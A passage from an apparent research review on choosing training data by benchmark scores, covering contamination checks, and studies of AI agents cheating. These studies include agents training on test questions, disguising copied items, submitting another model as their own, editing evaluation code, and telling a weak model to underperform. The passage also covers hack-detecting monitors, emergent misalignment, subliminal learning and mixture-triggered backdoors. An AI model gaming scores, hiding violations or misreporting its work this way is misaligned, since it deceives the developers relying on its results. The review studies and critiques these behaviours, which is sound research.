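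| FineWeb-Edu, 1.3 billion | +1.5 | −3.1 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.3 billion | +0.4 | −3.8 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

BETR again raised scores on the targeted benchmarks and lowered them on the others, but most of the loss came from LAMBADA, where it scored 10.3 to 19.2 points below random selection. On the other three held-out tasks, it stayed within 2.3 points of random selection. The four-task average is therefore a poor measure of how widely BETR's losses spread.

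The drop on LAMBADA itself is well supported, however, because the Apple results show it too. The Apple study used five of the seven targets that Kim and colleagues used. Selecting data for any one of those five lowered the LAMBADA score from 71.2 with unfiltered text to between 57.9 and 68.2.

The word filter shows that gains on the targets need not bring losses elsewhere. BETR's selections moved 0.3 to 0.4 bits away from the vocabulary of the four held-out tasks, while the word filter's stayed within 0.04 bits of random text. This may explain why only BETR had losses, though Kim and colleagues did not test this directly. They also warn that their filter had access to the target benchmarks' text, so its gains are an upper limit on what it could do for unknown tasks.

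*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports the other repetition, which used 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens. With a separate BETR dataset for each of six benchmarks, the models averaged 48.8% on their target benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for random selection. A model trained on a mixture of the six selections, each given a sixth of the token budget, averaged 44.4%, slightly worse than random selection. Its TriviaQA score fell from 15.6% to 11.6%, although TriviaQA was one of the six targets.

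The model got worse at something the data was meant to improve, which is a plain failure. The result also seems to conflict with Apple's, in which targeting ten benchmarks together raised the average by 6.3 points over unfiltered text. The Apple team ranked documents against all its targets together and trained one classifier. The later study selected data for each target separately and merged the results without removing duplicates, an approach its researchers consider deliberately simple. Their own method, which ranks documents by how strongly they activate the same parts of a language model as the target questions, reached 48.5% with the same kind of mixture. How a developer combines several targets can evidently matter as much as the choice of targets.

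The same experiment included the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which selects educational pages without reference to any benchmark. Compared with random selection, it raised the ARC Challenge score by 5.8 points but lowered the score by 1.2 points on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story. A filter for general quality therefore also favours some tasks, even if nobody chose those tasks as targets.

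Selecting training data for code can have similar effects. In *MIRA* (2026), a method that picks text to match a target's statistics scored highest on database queries, at 95.20. But it averaged 59.55 over four groups of programming tasks, below the 63.23 for random selection, which preserved a wider range of sources.

### Aiming at many benchmarks

The most encouraging result in the Apple study is that selecting data for 39 varied benchmarks produced models that also did well on the ten standard benchmarks, which played no part in that selection. On those ten, the models scored 65.0 with data from the *DataComp-LM* pool and 66.6 with data from Nemotron-CC, compared with 64.8 and 65.9 for models trained on data chosen by the *DataComp-LM* filter.

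To test whether the number of targets mattered, the team put the 39 benchmarks in random order and aimed BETR at the first one, two, five, ten, twenty and then all of them. The average score on the ten unseen benchmarks hardly changed between one target and five, then rose steadily as more were added. A second random order gave the same pattern.

To test whether benchmarks make unusually good targets, the team replaced them with other kinds of text. Targeting code from GitHub gave an average score of 52.3 on the ten standard benchmarks and targeting Wikipedia gave 55.9, compared with 56.0 for unfiltered data. The examples used to train the *DataComp-LM* filter gave 60.2, a collection of mathematics exercises gave 60.4, and the 39 benchmarks gave 60.9. The mathematics exercises did surprisingly well, given that none of the ten benchmarks focuses on mathematics. The question-and-answer form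 may matter as well as the subject.

Broad targeting also lowered some scores. On the *DataComp-LM* pool, training on the data aimed at the 39 gave a score of 58.3 on HellaSwag, against 60.5 for unfiltered text, and 79.4 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, against 80.7. According to the fitted curves, it took about twice as much computation as training on unfiltered text to reach the same PIQA score. The ten "unseen" benchmarks also resemble the 39 more than that word suggests. Both sets contain science questions, trivia and commonsense reasoning, nearly all in English and with short answers, so the experiment does not show that the same data would help with long conversations, software projects or other languages.

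The overlap between the selected documents did not show which models would perform alike. The *DataComp-LM* filter and BETR targeted at the 39 benchmarks had only 32% of their documents in common, yet the resulting models had almost identical averages on both sets of benchmarks. The two BETR selections had 47% in common but produced models with different strengths.

The trade-off may be milder for larger models, because they do best with less strict filtering. The Apple researchers suggest combining lighter filtering with varied targets, but they did not train models large enough to find out whether this removes the trade-off.

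### Knowing the subject and knowing the test

A higher score may also mean that a model has become familiar with a type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this in 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. With the same amount of training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

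The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, they found no significant difference between the older and newer models. When they gave the practice only to older models, it produced a lead much like the one the newer models had shown.

On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no apparent lead under the usual scoring, which measures the probability a model assigns to the text of each answer. They did lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, the format of MMLU. The newer models therefore seem to have been better at the format, and memorised test questions were probably not the main cause of their lead.

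Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is "not a malpractice". They count choosing pretraining data through benchmark experiments as one form of it, and cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 language models as examples. They object to comparing models that have had different amounts of this training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this concern. Its rankings of models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better after every model had adapted to the task.

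Part of a benchmark gain from data selection may therefore be easy to obtain in other ways. The Apple team did not check whether BETR's advantage survives post-training. If a short period of practice gave models trained on other data the same scores, the advantage would matter little to a developer who was going to post-train the model anyway. But in the 56-model study, models with more pretraining computation still scored higher after practice, so differences in what models have learned can persist.

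### When narrowing is a choice

Some developers want a specialized model. *DeGMatch* (2026) selected a separate set of 10,000 reasoning examples for each of eight mathematics benchmarks. The resulting scores averaged 60.73, compared with 58.80 for a model trained on the full pool of 93,000 examples. The training budgets were not equal, but a developer with one kind of mathematics problem to solve would have good reason to prefer the smaller, targeted set.

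Whether a dataset is a good choice depends on what the developer needs. The Apple data aimed at TriviaQA raised that score by 15.1 points over unfiltered text. The gain extended to WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, where the score rose from 19.8 to 23.1, but the HellaSwag score fell by 5.7 points. That loss would hardly matter to a company building a quiz app. It would be a problem for a company that used TriviaQA to measure general ability, and the company couldn't detect it from the TriviaQA score alone.

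A developer who knows how people will use a model can estimate whether specialising is worthwhile. The data aimed at HellaSwag gained 5.4 points on HellaSwag and lost 18.1 on TriviaQA. Suppose a model's work consists only of these two kinds of task, with a share p like HellaSwag, and that a point on either is equally valuable. The change in its usefulness is then

5.4p − 18.1(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 77%. An automated search that sees only the HellaSwag score behaves as if p were 100%. That is a reasonable setting for some specialist models, but the developer has to make the decision, because nothing in the score indicates the right value of p.

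## Leaked test questions and manipulated scores

A model trained for a narrow target at least gets better at the target tasks, but a score can also rise when the model has learned nothing useful. The score S(π) = E(T(M0, D_π)) measures the data fairly only if the dataset D_π contains no test items and the starting model M0, the training procedure T and the evaluation E stay fixed. Contamination breaks the first condition. An agent can break the second by swapping in a better starting model or editing the program that computes the score. An agent that breaks either condition to raise its score is reward hacking, but contamination also happens by accident.

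Even a small leak can inflate a score noticeably. Suppose a model would get 30% of a 448-question test right, but 5% of the questions, about 22, leak into its training data. If it memorises those answers, its score rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 33.5%. The extra 3.5 points are about five times DataMaster's lead over Alibaba's instruct model on GPQA.

### Exact copies, near copies and paraphrases

The simplest contamination check looks for identical text. A program converts each test question and training example into a short code called a hash, then removes any training example whose hash matches a test question's. This is fast and almost never flags uncontaminated text, but it misses reworded questions because changing even one word changes the hash.

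N-gram matching can still detect a leaked test question after small edits. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The program counts how many of a test question's n-grams also occur in the training data. For example, the invented test question "A baker sells 24 loaves on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many loaves does she sell in total?" has 21 words and therefore 19 three-word sequences.

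| Text in the training data | Exact match? | Three-word sequences in common |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | Yes | 19 of 19 |
| The same question with "Wednesday" for "Tuesday" | No | 16 of 19 |
| "Monday's sales at a bakery came to 24 loaves, and Tuesday's were double that. Find the two-day total." | No | 0 of 19 |

The paraphrase passes both checks. It has the same numbers, reasoning and answer (72) as the test question, but the longest sequence the two share is "24 loaves".

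The choice of n matters too. With 13-word sequences, the "Wednesday" version would also pass, because all nine sequences in the original question include "Tuesday". Shorter sequences catch more copies but also match unrelated text, since phrases like "how many loaves" are common. A check that compared meanings might catch the paraphrase, but it would also flag ordinary exercises about doubling and adding, which developers have good reason to use.

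Developers can also retrain without the suspect text and see whether the score falls, as the Apple team did for BETR. That measures the effect of the overlap they found, but not of any paraphrases they missed.

### Why open web search raises the risk

Many benchmarks are public, and an agent looking for useful data writes search queries that describe what the benchmark tests. The agent is therefore quite likely to find the benchmark itself, or something made from it.

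Rank and colleagues found that the public copy of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, has a subset called "train" that contains the evaluation questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this, and across 12 runs on BFCL, it broke the contamination rule with three of the four base models. Claude Opus 4.6 used a public collection of coding exercises that included problems derived from HumanEval, a kind of leak that an agent can't avoid just by staying away from the benchmark's own page.

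A search guided by scores also tends to keep datasets that contain leaked test questions. Suppose one candidate dataset in a hundred contains them. An agent that tries 40 datasets then has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of trying at least one contaminated dataset. Leaked questions raise the score, so if the agent tries such a dataset, it is likely to be part of the winning policy, even without deliberate cheating.

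Agents also look up answers while taking a test. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Scale AI caught models searching the web for answers to benchmark questions. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of these benchmarks, though part of the fall may come from losing legitimate information. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* names solutions found on the internet as the most common loophole in its tests of agents that work in a terminal. An agent that can find answers during a test could also add them to a training set, though neither example involves training data.

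### DataMaster's audit

To guard against leaks, Du and colleagues' DataMaster blocks benchmark pages, discussions of the Kaggle contests and web addresses that match the names of test sets. It removes training examples whose hashes match those of test items. It also records the address, time and content hash of every outside example so that people can trace suspicious ones later.

The team then audited the 7,479 training examples that the agent had found for GPQA. It found no exact or fuzzy (close but imperfect) matches. The overlap in sequences of three to five words was between 0.08% and 1.06%. Du and colleagues attribute this overlap to shared terminology, which is plausible because any two texts about organic chemistry will share some phrases.

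The audit makes it very unlikely that the agent copied the GPQA test wholesale. The fuzzy and n-gram results are more useful evidence than the lack of exact matches, because the hash filter should already have removed any exact matches. These results do not rule out paraphrases like the bakery example. Accidental paraphrases could hardly explain most of DataMaster's gain of 55 questions, because the agent would have had to come across dozens of them. But DataMaster's lead over Alibaba's model was only three questions, and three paraphrases could account for that while barely affecting the overlap figures.

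Du and colleagues report this audit for only one of the seven post-training benchmarks. They give no comparable figures for HumanEval or BFCL, where Rank and colleagues repeatedly caught other agents training on test items.

### Rule-breaking in PostTrainBench

Agents in PostTrainBench have ten hours and one GPU per run. They may not train on test data, change the evaluation program or submit a model that they did not train from the assigned base. In each run, a judge based on GPT-5.1 Codex checks the agent's code for signs of contamination or a forbidden model. If it finds any, the run receives the untrained base model's score.

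Agents often mentioned the contamination rule in their reasoning and mostly followed it. But when Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs. Eight of those flags were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs, so the judge flagged two-thirds of its HumanEval runs if each flag refers to a different run. Kimi K2.5 broke the rule on four benchmarks. GPT-5.3 Codex received one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

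Some violations were blatant, such as when MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. According to a comment in the code, the purpose was to overfit. Other violations were partly disguised. In one run, Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems and changed the function names but kept the logic and test cases, so exact matching would not detect the copies.

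Other cases are harder to classify. Opus 4.6 looked at which BFCL questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples to address those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench evaluation files and wrote examples to match their themes and grading criteria. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination, although the judge's instructions allowed agents to look at test questions as long as they did not train on them. Developers who choose data to resemble a benchmark, as the Apple team did, also use its questions as a guide. An example written to fix one test question is much closer to a copy of it than a web page on the same subject is, but there is no obvious point at which targeting becomes cheating.

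Agents also interfered with the comparison in other ways. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished instruct model as its own work. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent running on Codex edited the evaluation software to inflate its scores. Gemini 3 Pro changed its model's configuration so the evaluation program would use a different prompt format, though it disclosed this in its final message.

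Long sessions can make rules harder to follow. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context window.

They also suggest that more capable agents break rules more often, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. Their results give little support for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 broke the rules with scores less than half as high. More capable agents may hide violations better, which these counts cannot measure because they include only the violations the judge found.

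Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations and flag honest work. In several of the clearest cases, the agent described what it was doing in code comments, and without those comments the violations might have gone unnoticed. One of the study's best-known results therefore needs a careful check. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The run kept its score, so it presumably passed the judge, but the same agent repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions.

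### Autodata: measuring a question by the gap between two models

When an agent writes new training questions, it is impractical to measure each one's value by training a model on it. Meta's *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each question to a weak model and a strong one, on the theory that the weak model can learn from a question that only the strong one can answer. The similarly named AutoData of Meng and colleagues is a different system that searches for a rule to select existing data.

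In the main experiment, the agent runs on the model Kimi K2.5 and directs a second instance of the same model to read a computer science paper and write a question, a reference answer and a grading scheme. A checker looks for flaws, such as background text that gives away the answer. The weak model, with 4 billion parameters, and the strong one, with 397 billion, then answer three times each, and Kimi K2.5 also grades the answers. The agent accepts a question if it meets these main conditions:

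- The weak model averages at most 65%, with no single answer above 75%.
- The strong model averages at least 60% but less than 95%.
- The strong model's average is at least 20 points higher.

If a question fails, the agent passes on the reason and asks for a new question from a different angle. This typically takes three to five rounds per paper. The system produced 2,117 accepted questions from more than 10,000 papers.

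On questions written in a single attempt, the strong model averaged 73.3% and the weak one 71.4%. On the accepted questions, the averages were 77.8% and 43.7%. The system discarded every question without a wide gap, so the wider average gap is not independent evidence of better data. Better evidence comes from a training experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained on accepted questions outperformed one trained on single-attempt questions, on test questions of both kinds. The methods under comparison generated all the test questions, 100 per test, so the experiment does not show whether the gain extends to questions from other sources.

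An agent can also widen the gap without improving the question. Kulikov and colleagues saw agents change the weak model's prompt to tell it to be weak. Suppose the strong model scores 78% on a question and the weak one 70%. The question fails because the gap is only 8 points. If the agent tells the weak model to perform badly and its score drops to 40%, the gap becomes 38 points and the unchanged question passes.

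The team has partly addressed this, but some questions that legitimately met the conditions still had doubtful value because they depended on specific experimental numbers from the paper rather than on reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. A strong model may do better on such a question, but learning one paper's results is unlikely to make the weak model a better researcher.

Autodata also has an outer loop, in which a second system rewrites the agent's instructions and code. It analyzes failed attempts, proposes a change, and keeps it only if more questions pass on a set of validation papers. Over 233 rounds it kept 126 changes, and the pass rate rose from 12.8% to 42.4%.

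This shows that the system got much better at producing questions that satisfy the rule. It doesn't show whether the questions became better training data, because the pass rate measures only the gap and the other acceptance conditions. Some of the improvement may be luck or overfitting, because the outer loop used the same 25 validation papers to decide which changes to keep. Kulikov and colleagues averaged repeated evaluations, which reduces random variation but not the dependence on those 25 papers.

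A similar problem arises when an agent writes tests instead of training data. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build the hardest benchmarks it could for two models. The easy way to do that is to write impossible tasks, so the researchers also had the agent's underlying model, in a separate role as judge, check every version for correctness, feasibility and other qualities. In one run, the version with the lowest score so far, 47.4, failed the feasibility check. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually reached 43.5 with every check passed. In another case, files that came with the tasks gave away the answers, so the models scored close to the maximum, and the score alone could not distinguish this leak from a test that was too easy.

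### HackBench: finding the hack in a long record

Another model could check the record of an agent's work for cheating. The same Meta paper introduces HackBench, which measures how well models do this. It contains records of 169 research agent runs with reward hacking, across 13 machine learning tasks. In 41 runs the agent hacked without prompting. In the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert a hack into a real run and adjust the later output to match.

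Some agents hacked their scores by adding the test set to their training data. Others fabricated result files. Others deliberately exploited the selection effect by changing the grading program to keep the score from the best random seed instead of the average.

The difficulty is that a typical run has 264 commands and only one of them is part of a hack. A monitor, the model doing the checking, has to return the numbers of the offending commands. *Precision* is the share of the commands it flags that really are part of a hack, and *recall* is the share of the hacking commands that it finds. The F1 score combines the two:

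F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a run has two hacking commands and the monitor flags three commands, one of them correctly, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40.

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 70 | 73 |
| Muse Wonder | 61 | 68 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 55 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 57 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 59 | 55 |
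| GPT-5.5 | 51 | 55 | 58 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 45 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 37 | 33 |

All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100, rounded to whole numbers. The average F1 can be lower than both other averages because the researchers calculated F1 for each run and then averaged the scores.

HackBench tests whether a monitor can locate a hack in a run known to contain one, so the best score, 64.88 by Opus 5, does not mean that Opus 5 correctly classifies 65% of runs. A monitor could be more useful than its F1 suggests to a developer who only wants to know which runs a person should examine, because finding one of several hacking commands may be enough. But HackBench has no honest runs, so it does not measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm.

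The natural hacks may also be easier to find than average, because GPT-5.6 Sol screened the runs for candidates before people checked them, and any hack it missed was left out. The inserted hacks avoid this problem, but they may differ from hacks that agents come up with on their own.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these studies examine one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to test what happens when agents can see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code to get past it.

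In the first experiment, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams after Vaid removed it. A search for training data that accepts policies on their score alone has much the same rule, though Vaid did not test such a search.

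Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all of them as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

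Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

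Agents that search for data often share records as well. In DataMaster's shared memory, for example, a contaminated dataset with a high score would look like a success worth repeating. Vaid's results suggest that deleting the dataset might not be enough if the record of how it raised the score remained. But the experiments covered only programming problems that agents could not pass without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. An agent searching for data can usually raise its score by legitimate means, so it may be less likely to cheat.

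### Do newer models cheat less?

The evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in all of Vaid's tests, and in all 84 cases where it saw a faulty test accept a cheat, it reported the test. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had 12 flags in 84 runs on PostTrainBench. Vaid's tests involve writing a short program, while PostTrainBench involves training a language model for ten hours, so the tasks are too different for these results to show an improvement.

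Cheating rates among OpenAI's models do not follow a simple trend either. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86% of agents using the older GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 96% for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Developers' rankings can also change with the task. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.

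The effect of forbidding cheating is just as unclear. In preliminary experiments for HackBench, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. But *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, found that telling agents not to cheat lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average, and more than half still cheated. The findings may differ because agents have more chances to cheat when every task contains a planted shortcut. Agents searching the open web for training data may have similar opportunities, since test questions are often easy to find there.

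## Harmful effects of data that a capability score misses

An agent can follow every rule, avoid every test question and still choose data that makes a model dangerous. Most scores used in data selection measure what a model can do, such as solve programming problems, and not how it behaves toward users. Two datasets can therefore produce models that have the same score but behave very differently, and a search that uses only the score does not favor the safer dataset.

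### Equal scores, different models

Suppose a team wants a model for medical questions and scores each dataset by how accurately a model trained on it answers exam questions. The team does not measure the harm H, which here is the share of patients' everyday questions that the model answers with dangerous advice. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Dataset | Contents | Score S | Harm H |
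|---|---|---|---|
| A | Textbooks | 58% | 1% |
| B | Textbooks and posts by reckless amateurs | 58% | 9% |
| C | Exam answers and posts by reckless amateurs | 61% | 12% |
| D | General web pages | 52% | 2% |

If the team has only A and B, they tie on the score, although B leads to dangerous advice nine times as often as A. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected harm of 5%. With all four datasets, the search picks C, the most harmful. A team that knew H would probably accept an exam score three points lower to get A.

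More generally, suppose S and H follow a joint bell curve across the candidate policies, with correlation ρ, and H has mean μ_H and standard deviation σ_H. A policy whose score is z standard deviations above the mean then has an expected harm of μ_H + ρσ_H z. The best of k independent scores is on average c_k standard deviations above the mean, where c_k is the multiplier from the table on the winner's curse, so

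E[H of the winner] = μ_H + ρ c_k σ_H

If ρ is zero, the winner is on average as harmful as a policy picked at random, no matter how long the search runs. If ρ is 0.5, the winner's expected harm is 0.8 standard deviations above average after 10 attempts and 1.1 after 50. If ρ is negative, which could happen if the most abusive pages are also the most garbled, the search reduces harm without anyone intending it.

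The sign of ρ depends on the pool and the benchmarks, and it can be positive for toxic text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models' output safer but lowered their benchmark scores. A search guided by those benchmarks would tend to put the toxic text back.

### Emergent misalignment

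Training data can cause harm that does not resemble the data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

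Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), but did not see it when they used correct code. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other fields, from law to car maintenance, and got broad misalignment each time. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to catch by reading the data.

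None of these researchers used a benchmark score to choose the data, so the experiments do not show that a search would select it. On many benchmarks it would score worse than other data, since training on wrong medical advice should lower a medical exam score. Insecure code is more worrying because a benchmark such as HumanEval checks whether a program produces the right output, and a program with a security flaw often does. Training on secure or insecure versions of the same examples could plausibly produce the same score.

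Later work suggests that the effect is more predictable and less uniform than it first appeared. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from the data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spread more easily to the same kind of request on a new topic than to a new kind of request on the same topic.

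These results help a developer decide where to look, but they also mean that a test far from the training data can miss the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers on a standard set of questions for detecting misalignment, and it was as accurate as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

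How easy it is to repair such a model may depend on how one checks. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw a fast recovery, after only 40 examples of safe financial advice, but noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when the prompt resembled a coding task.

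### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning* in 2025. Unlike insecure code, which contains flaws, the training data in this case contains no visible trace of the trait it passes on.

The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. For example, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune the student on them without the instruction about cats. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could also pass from teacher to student this way. The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same model.

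Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and prompted. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. Developers set the add-on's size with a number called the rank. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. A student whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned them in 50.4% when it had the same system prompt in training and testing, but in only 19.9% when the test prompt called it ChatGPT instead of Qwen. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at all.

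The word "artifact" in the title may be too strong. In experiments described below, Clarke and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Google model, though it later faded in most runs. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed to a student even when the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token. That transfer was stronger than in the usual design. Subliminal learning is fragile, but changing one feature of the setup does not reliably prevent it.

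Subliminal transfer matters for data selection because agents increasingly use other models to write or rewrite training data. In an extension of Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues had Claude Code select 10,000 examples and rewrite them with a model the researchers supplied. After ten rounds, the score was 34.1 with Qwen3.5-9B as the rewriter and 32.8 with Gemma3-4B. A search that compared rewriters by score alone would choose Qwen3.5-9B, whatever traits it had. Subliminal transfer is unlikely in this case because the trained model belongs to a different family from either rewriter. But developers often write training data with a larger or earlier version of their own model. The automatic audit in Curation-Bench checks for overlap with test questions, so it would not flag a list of random numbers, whichever model generated it.

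### Harm that appears only in a mixture

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the effect of a mixture of data is not the sum of the effects of its parts. A developer who tests each new source separately and keeps the ones that do no harm may therefore miss harm that appears only when the sources are combined.

Researchers told the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user named Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, none containing any German, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A new copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. This is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour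 that a particular cue, called a trigger, sets off. The ordinary lists alone had no effect either, so adding the separate effects of the two sets would have predicted no German answers.

Longer training does not explain the result. Clarke and colleagues trained another student on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required, and it still never answered in German.

They propose an explanation based on regression. In the 5,000 lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the model can fit the data by linking German to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change, because the task accounts for much more of the text. An ordinary conversation includes no number lists, so the German never appears. The added lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the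 share of the trait that appears when a conversation mentions the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

In this formula, n_p is the number of examples that carry the trait and n_c is the number of clean ones. The number q ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the task, to 1, if they match it exactly. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and n_p = 5,000, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%, without clean data. With 100,000 matching clean examples, it rises to 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the formula's close match with the experiment is not independent evidence for it. The formula also doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from 50,000 such lists without any clean data.

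The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, after adding a white patch to some of the digits from 0 to 4 and mislabelling those as 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other correctly labelled digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between patched and unpatched digits from 0 to 4 rather than the amount of data added.

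The experiment closest to a safety problem used examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. Developers use such prompts so that a model associates cheating with the instruction and behaves well without it. Under that prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of general questions before training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. The rate was 15.7% when the reward-hacking examples made up 20% of the dataset and the rest were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to 4.5% of the questions, about the same as before training. The team reports each run at its worst point, which makes the rates look higher, but it did so for both kinds of dataset.

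The clean data has to resemble the harmful data to have this effect. When school mathematics problems replaced normal answers to similar tasks, the misalignment rate was 6.0%, no higher than without clean data. The language experiments used only two small models and data the researchers constructed, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident. Still, agents such as DataMaster routinely create mixtures that nobody has tested for harm, and methods such as LESS do not account for such interactions.

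### Whose material filters remove

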